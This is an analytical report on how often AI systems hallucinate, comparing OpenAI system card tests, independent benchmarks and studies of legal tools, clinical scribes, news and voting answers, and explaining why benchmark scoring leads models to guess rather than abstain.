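In 2026 OpenAI switched to harder prompts for testing hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, has no hallucination test. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, reports results on three sets of prompts that OpenAI chose to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate. The first set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, the second consists of conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

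OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, uses only the flagged conversations. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions released in August, uses all three sets again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses only the flagged conversations.

| Card | Model | Prompts | Result |
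|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Representative | Major error in 4.8% of responses |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Representative | Major error in 5.8% of responses |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | None | None |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three hard sets | Significantly fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
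| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (updated) | Three hard sets | Roughly 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Flagged | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI warns in the September card that it expects the new error rates, measured on flagged conversations, to be "much higher than the true error rates in production". When errors are rare, a developer needs many thousands of ordinary conversations to show that a new model is better, but fewer hard ones. However, a customer cannot use the rates from hard conversations to estimate how often to expect a false answer.

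Tests built from flagged conversations can also exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. Each model always misses the same questions, but the two models' errors are unrelated. A test built from the older model's errors would give it an error rate of 100% and the newer model about 10%, although neither is better. The effect in OpenAI's tests must be weaker, since the flags came from users of several earlier models and many errors vary from one try to the next. In the July card, the measure of how often a model repeats the flagged error is more susceptible to this effect than the measure of overall errors. GPT-5.6 Sol improved significantly on the first measure, but its overall error rate on the same conversations was only slightly lower than GPT-5.5's.

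News reports tend to give the relative figures without the warning. The Verge (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in flagged conversations. Halving an error rate is always an improvement, but a reduction from 20% to 10% leaves a much less reliable product than a reduction from 2% to 1%. The percentage reduction may also differ for ordinary questions. In August, OpenAI found that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by over 60% on high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets.

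### Deployment simulation

OpenAI also uses deployment simulation to forecast how a new model will behave in ordinary use. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes the model's last reply and has the new model write another. An automatic grader then labels the new replies, and OpenAI converts the counts into rates per 100,000. For the July card, it used conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out any with images or other media.

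Only two of the categories have to do with facts. They are fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, which, judging by its name, covers replies that hide the model's doubts. OpenAI forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. It described the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low but noted that the grader for this category is less precise than others. When a behaviour is this rare, most of the grader's flags could be false alarms, so the reported rate deserves little weight.

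The 10% reduction is also uncertain. OpenAI called a change significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing several categories. With ten independent categories and no real changes, at least one category would show a "significant" change about 65% of the time.

OpenAI can measure the method's error by simulating a model it has already released. It had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own past replies and compared the simulated rates with the actual ones. For the group of categories that includes fabricated facts, the two rates differed by a median factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that really occurs 30 times in 100,000 might be estimated at 20 or 45. For content that breaks OpenAI's rules, such as harassment, the median factor was 1.2.

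OpenAI may still be able to detect a 10% change in the rate when its forecasts are off by 50%, because it compares one simulation with another, and an error common to both cancels out. The forecast change is therefore more trustworthy than the forecast rate. Confirming it requires checking whether the rate changes as predicted after release. OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 this way because it had since changed the method too much.

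The simulation also replaces only the last reply. The earlier turns come from the old model and a user reacting to it, so the method can't show a new model building on its own mistakes over several turns.

### AA-Omniscience and the habit of guessing

OpenAI's cards compare OpenAI's models with each other. Other developers publish cards too, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that an Anthropic card contains a lot that an OpenAI card lacks, though the remark was about the cards as a whole rather than hallucination rates. Even if every developer reported a hallucination rate, customers couldn't rank the models by it unless the prompts, graders and settings matched, so they need a test that asks every model the same questions.

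The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. In late October it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

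GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are false. If it answered 80% of the questions correctly, it would be wrong on 59% of the other 20%, or about 12% of all questions. If it answered 50% correctly, it would be wrong on about 30%.

Results for two older OpenAI models show how far the measures can differ. OpenAI tested both models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the first three.

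| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |

The smaller model looks far better on the AA-Omniscience measure, at 33% compared with 89% for gpt-5-thinking. It knows much less but usually abstains when it doesn't know. However, a larger share of the answers it does give are wrong, so someone who sees only the answers would do better with gpt-5-thinking. A firm that can pass unanswered questions to its staff might prefer the smaller model, which gives 26 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 40, as long as the staff can handle the 52 it leaves unanswered.

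The AA-Omniscience rate is therefore best read as a measure of how a model behaves when it lacks an answer. This behavior may be the more important property for a firm whose customers ask about obscure products or unpublished rules. For such a firm, the difference between 59% and 11% is large enough to matter, even though the two models ran at different effort settings.

### HalluHard

Most of these tests grade one reply at a time, but people often ask follow-up questions and want sources. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of use, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After each reply, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

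For law, research and medicine, the grader takes up to five claims from each reply, finds the cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For example, one model cited a real paper about SimpleQA but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when their answers must not change over time. For programming, the grader marks a whole reply as wrong if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

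The table shows the percentage of claims that failed, or of replies in the case of programming.

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

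Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 61.9% without search. Fan and colleagues couldn't test it with search because their grader couldn't open the links it returned.

Search helped most in research and medicine. It didn't clearly help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus 4.5 with programming, where the small increases could be due to chance. It was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would therefore miss most of the errors. Unsupported claims remained common partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

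In the three fields with citations, models made more errors in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models treating their earlier mistakes as fact. Of the incorrect references in the first reply, 3–20% reappeared later. Programming errors, however, became less common as conversations went on, probably because users' questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

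More reasoning didn't reliably reduce errors. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

HalluHard's rates are many times higher than those from ChatGPT conversations because of several differences in design. Fan and colleagues chose subjects where detailed knowledge is rare in training data and required a citation for every factual claim, even from models that couldn't look one up. They also counted a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't support it. They note that models in the GPT-5 family can reach an error rate of around 1% without browsing on LongFact, a public benchmark about well-documented subjects. Both results can be correct, since a model that is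 reliable on well-documented subjects may still be unreliable on the details of one court case.

The grader seems good enough to support these conclusions. It agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of judgements about references and 87.9% of judgements about content, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgements. However, this check covered only about 120 claims, all from research questions. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

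Fan and colleagues separately tested models with short questions about obscure and invented subjects. Models tended to abstain when asked about a paper or artwork that didn't exist, but to answer wrongly about real ones that few people have heard of. This qualifies Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat rare and nonexistent concepts alike. A model that abstains more on rare concepts may also abstain more on nonexistent ones, yet still guess more often about the rare ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that real but obscure subjects appear just enough in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. A firm that tests its assistant only with made-up products could therefore underestimate how often the assistant will be wrong about real products that few customers buy.

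### What the rates mean for everyday use

The December 2025 test is the best guide here to error rates on ordinary questions with browsing on. It implies that about one response in 17 from GPT-5.2 Thinking contained a major falsehood. If errors were independent, someone who read ten responses would have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one. Later models made fewer errors than their predecessors on hard prompts, so the rate on ordinary questions is probably lower now, but we can't tell from those tests by how much. The one-in-17 figure is also an average over everything people ask. Errors should be less common on well-known subjects and far more common on obscure case law.

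Measured error rates also depend on the reasoning setting. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use because these account for "the vast majority of usage". The figures in the GPT-5.2 announcement and the AA-Omniscience figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 come from tests at maximum effort, which few people use for everyday questions.

Outsiders can repeat some of these tests but not the ones on ChatGPT conversations. The August 2025 card includes OpenAI's grading instructions for the tests on public question sets, so anyone can rerun those. The conversations have to stay private, so nobody outside the company can check whether the prompts were representative or whether errors graded as minor would have mattered to the people who asked. OpenAI's description of the test also omits the number of conversations used, so readers can't calculate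 a margin of error for the 4.8%.

A published error rate also applies to only one version of a model. OpenAI added its first safety results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on September 22, 2026. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October update to both models, an addendum for another update to GPT-6 Luna, dated October 29, and an addendum for a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A firm that chose GPT-6 Luna because of the September results could have been using a different version within six weeks.

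## Measured error rates in law, medicine, news and public information

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT are averages over everything people ask. Other researchers have tested AI systems on narrower tasks, such as finding court rulings, writing up medical appointments and telling voters when to register. The error rates they found range from about 1% to more than 80%, partly because the studies count different things.

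### Commercial legal research tools

Westlaw and LexisNexis, databases that lawyers use to find court decisions, now include AI assistants that search the database and write an answer from the results. The companies advertised this retrieval as a solution to hallucination. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

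In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) checked these claims with 202 questions between March and May 2024. They tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't keep only those the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or time, for example because a court had overturned an earlier ruling. Thirty asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise.

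People with legal training graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. Refusals and correct answers without a source counted as incomplete. Another grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them. The last column below is calculated from the others.

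| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were wrong. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for errors. All three tools hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4 did when it answered without retrieving documents.

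Many of the errors involved real sources. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. That answer is "hallucination-free" only in the sense that its link leads to a real document.

These rates are for products as they were in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. The benchmarking company Vals AI ran a later test in July 2025 and reported it in *VLAIR*. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product they came from. ChatGPT averaged 80% accuracy, and three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78–81%. Lawyers working without generative AI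 scored lower, though Vals AI thinks their shorter answers may have lowered their scores.

Graders gave partial credit and could take marks off for missing points, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors that expect poor results have a reason to stay out, so the scores may overstate the market's overall accuracy.

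The 2024 rates for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI are therefore still in use. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) cites them as the evidence on commercial tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change fast.

### General-purpose models on legal work

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 case citations from the responses against two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its reference number. The hallucination rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but it rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

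These rates are a lower limit because the test didn't count real cases cited for points they don't support. Part of the rise may come from which cases the models cited, and how many. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, while GPT-4o and later models cited more cases per document, and GPT-4o's cases were far less well known. A brief with obscure citations may be more useful to a lawyer, but it takes longer to check.

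Demir tested newer models on multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one, so the right answer was "none of the listed holdings". Six general-purpose models still picked a holding in 38% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (the much older GPT-4o-mini) of those questions. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning. A specialised model called Jev picked a wrong holding less often, in 30% of those questions, but it also declined to choose in 26% of the questions that did list the correct holding.

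Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, analysed eight systems that answer from a fixed legal text, either the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) or a national civil code in French. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with a keyword search had the lowest error rate per claim. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support or contradicted the evidence, but 20.1% of its answers included at least one such claim, because the average answer contained 18 claims. If the errors had been independent, about 24% of answers would have included one, so the errors were only slightly clustered.

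### Court filings with invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls fake citations the best-known mistake of legal AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

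*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. Besides invented cases, it includes real authorities cited for propositions they don't support, which Demir counted in 933 of 2,203 matters.

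Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries in the database in October 2026. Most of them (885) involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. The database has no AI tool listed for 466 of the lawyers' cases, and a tool with more users would appear more often even if it were more accurate. Readers therefore can't use these counts to compare the accuracy of tools such as ChatGPT and Westlaw.

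*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the legal software vendor Clio, compares about 955 documented US hallucinations with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. But most of those cases probably involved no AI. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study that ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 random federal complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. The detector flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. If other filings are similar, dividing only by the cases that involved AI would raise Clio's rate at least fivefold. Counting undetected hallucinations would raise it further, by an unknown amount.

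Checking the filings directly is difficult too. Sobel, Liu and Park looked for invalid citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they offer is that people are also bad at citation. A few thousand invented cases could easily go unnoticed among ordinary typing mistakes in a collection that large, so the result is compatible with Charlotin's count.

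The trend is also uncertain. In April 2026 Charlotin was still saying that the rate was increasing, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By November his totals for the first three quarters of the year were 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered". Some of the decline may disappear as he adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23 but contained only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were from earlier periods.

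### Clinical notes and transcripts

An AI scribe transcribes a recorded medical appointment and drafts the clinical note, and either step can introduce errors. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, invented whole phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the recordings they tested. About 38% of the inventions were harmful in themselves, for example because they added violence or made false associations. The problem was worse for people who paused for long periods while speaking, a common symptom of the language disorder aphasia. The tests used 2023 versions of Whisper, so the rate is mostly of historical interest.

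*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences written by language models in 18 experimental set-ups. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. The study classed 44% of the hallucinations as significant, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

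If hallucinations occurred independently at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one, and about 18% would contain a significant one. Clustering would lower both figures. The 1.47% is an average over 18 set-ups, some of which were presumably worse than any a hospital would buy. The omission rate can't simply be added to it, because omitted sentences aren't in the note and the two rates therefore probably have different denominators.

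*Beyond human ears* reports hallucination rates of around 1–3% in the more favourable studies. It warns that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include inconsistencies and omissions, so the published rates aren't directly comparable.

Studies of AI scribes in actual clinics tend to report quality scores instead of error rates. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments, one written by a clinician and one by the scribe. The scribe scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83), a gap small enough to be chance, and clearly higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). Neither score measures how many notes contain a dangerous mistake.

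The same is true of a larger test, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, which compared notes by an AI scribe from the company Suki with specialists' notes for 97 visits. Two clinical experts scored every note. The study refers to the scribe as "our" platform, so it isn't independent. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* likewise reports only ratings. Physicians and psychologists found the notes clear but rated them lower for thoroughness and accuracy.

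In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a medical group asked its clinicians to audit a random selection of their own notes. They rarely found hallucinations or omissions. Self-auditing probably misses errors, since a busy clinician may have forgotten the same detail that the scribe left out. According to the study, omissions were the most common error in other research.

An AI scribe's errors should also be compared with those in clinicians' own notes. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes with transcripts and found material discrepancies in every note, so a hospital that rejects an AI scribe for its mistakes may go back to notes that are no better. A useful trial would count inventions and omissions in both kinds of note, using the same graders and severity levels.

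### News answers and search summaries

The largest international test of AI answers about news comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages, and professional journalists graded the answers.

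The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This figure includes problems with sources and with separating fact from opinion, though newspapers often reported it as the share of answers that were wrong. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented or outdated details. The 20% is the closest to a hallucination rate. Including minor problems, the share of faulty answers was 81%, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

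Results also varied widely between products. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while the rate for each of the other three assistants was below 25%. The study followed up a smaller BBC test from February 2025, and in October the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok's rate was almost 52%, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). If all four chatbots answered the same questions, the other three must have averaged about 31%.

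Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, by one of Forum AI's experts, reports a sample of more than 12,500 expert-judged answers. Judging by its size and grading categories, this is probably the NewsBench test that Wilde and colleagues describe. If so, ordinary users should see errors less often than in the test, because some of its questions were deliberately difficult.

People also read AI summaries at the top of search results, often without asking for them. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and these summaries on false narratives from foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries did worse. The test covered deliberate falsehoods, so it doesn't measure how often summaries are wrong about everyday questions.

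### Voting information

Voting rules are a good test of public information because each question has an official answer and a mistake can cause someone to lose their vote. In October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

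The researchers found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR story, adds that 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones for one Michigan district, so anyone who relied on them could have registered too late.

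The choice of chatbot made more difference than the question. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions. Those four include AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, so the poor result for summaries in the propaganda test may not apply to questions with an official answer, although one of the four could have done much worse than the average.

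Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. Even if Anthropic's objection is right, the result matters to any firm that builds its own assistant on the developer interface, since its customers would get answers without those safeguards.

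In an earlier test, in January 2024, election officials and other experts rated 130 answers from five models to 26 questions that voters might ask (Proof News, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*). They judged half of the answers inaccurate (Las Vegas Sun, *AI doesn't have all the answers*). Models have improved since, but the two tests used different questions, graders and products, so better models can't account for the whole fall from 50% to 14%.

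### Comparing the rates

| Task and system | Date | What counts as an error | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw | Spring 2024 | False statement, or source that doesn't support it | Questions | 17% and 33% |
| Drafting legal documents, GPT-5.1 | Late 2025 | Case doesn't exist or has the wrong name | Citations | 6.6% |
| Questions on the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search | Published August 2026 | Unsupported or contradicted claim | Claims | 1.5% |
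| The same | The same | At least one such claim | Answers | 20.1% |
| Choosing a holding when none is right, six general models | Published October 2026 | Picking one anyway | Questions | 38–86% |
| Transcribing speech, Whisper | Published 2024 | Invented phrase or sentence | Recordings | About 1% |
| Drafting clinical notes, 18 set-ups | Published 2025 | Invention | Sentences | 1.5% |
| News questions, four assistants | Published October 2025 | Major accuracy error | Answers | 20% |
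| US election news, four chatbots | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Answers | Nearly 36% |
| Voting logistics, seven products | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated | Answers | 13.9% |

Much of the spread in error rates comes from differences in the unit measured. The lowest rates are shares of sentences, claims or short recordings, while most of the high rates are shares of whole answers. The two GDPR rows describe the same answers by the same system.

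Strict grading also raises the rates. When Das and colleagues paired GPT-5 with a search that matches meaning instead of keywords, 36.2% of its GDPR answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, but only 5.3% contained a contradicted one. This comparison needs some caution because, on the French civil code, the rate for contradicted claims alone is sometimes higher than the combined rate, which is impossible if both measures use the same evidence.

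Grading mistakes can affect a measured error rate more than the choice of grading standard does. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in recent surveys of AI research were fake. A corrected method for extracting and classifying the references lowered the rate to about 0.14%.

Among tests with similar units and grading, error rates seem to depend a good deal on how rare the facts are. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which models hallucinated least about the US Supreme Court and most about district courts, whose rulings far fewer people write about. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), language models got 66.9% of their references to precedents wrong but only 14.8% of those to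 statutes. Models also make more errors about very recent facts. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI found errors in 44% of answers to questions about breaking news and in 26% of answers to questions that don't depend on the latest news.

The error rate also depends on the documents a model is given. In the Japanese test, giving models the text of the law reduced hallucination. Clinical notes are the most favourable case because the model is given the whole conversation and doesn't need to search. Legal and voting questions are harder because the system first has to find the right document, and an outdated page may look just as relevant as the current one.

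Neither a newer model nor a more sophisticated search guarantees a lower rate. The table below shows the share of GDPR answers in Das and colleagues' tests that contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

| Search method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| By keyword | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| By meaning | 20.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 with one search method and worse with the other. Answer length may be part of the reason, since GPT-5 made more claims per answer with both methods.

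None of these tests covers a customer-service chatbot that answers from a firm's own rules. The systems Das and colleagues studied are the closest, because they also answer from a fixed set of documents. The systems' error rates ranged from 8.3% to 48.3% of answers, depending on the model, search method and legal text. That range is too wide to replace a firm's own measurements.

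## When a system should answer, abstain or pass a case to a person

A firm that knows its system's error rate can decide which cases the system should handle alone. The system can answer, abstain or pass the case to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how serious a mistake would be. Language models often choose badly, partly because most of the tests developers use to compare them give no credit for abstaining.

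### Why models guess

The usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing never scores worse. OpenAI compares this to an exam on which students bluff because a blank earns nothing. If two models have learned the same facts, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that abstains when unsure. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and models, so models still guess after later training meant to reduce guessing.

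On the SimpleQA test, OpenAI's o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison with both models instructed that only right answers would earn credit, and GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower score on the ordinary test came from abstaining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

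A different rule removes the reward for guessing. It gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty is 3, because it gains 0.2 points on average, but should abstain when the penalty is 9, because answering would lose it a full point.

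### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but few of the best-known AI tests use them. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but on its ten-point scale "I don't know" can score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer that contains hallucinations (5 or 6).

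Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. No single penalty suits every question. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out that a wrong birthday is usually harmless, but not if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. They also note that the "net score" Anthropic has used, with a penalty of 1, still rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong.

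To see whether open rubrics would change developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the penalty for wrong answers was stated, the remedy improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, however, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is little evidence about abstention.

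Stating a penalty for wrong answers doesn't ensure that a model will act on it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when abstaining on everything would have scored higher. In the tests by Kalai and colleagues on SimpleQA, models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but still too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since SimpleQA covers obscure facts and a model may detect a gap in its knowledge more easily than an error in its reasoning.

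These results are stronger evidence against relying on instructions in a finished product than against changing the benchmarks, because the benchmarks are meant to influence how developers train models. Mohamadi and colleagues found that training with penalties does work. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems with several penalties, three of which appear below. Some of the figures are calculated from the others.

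| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

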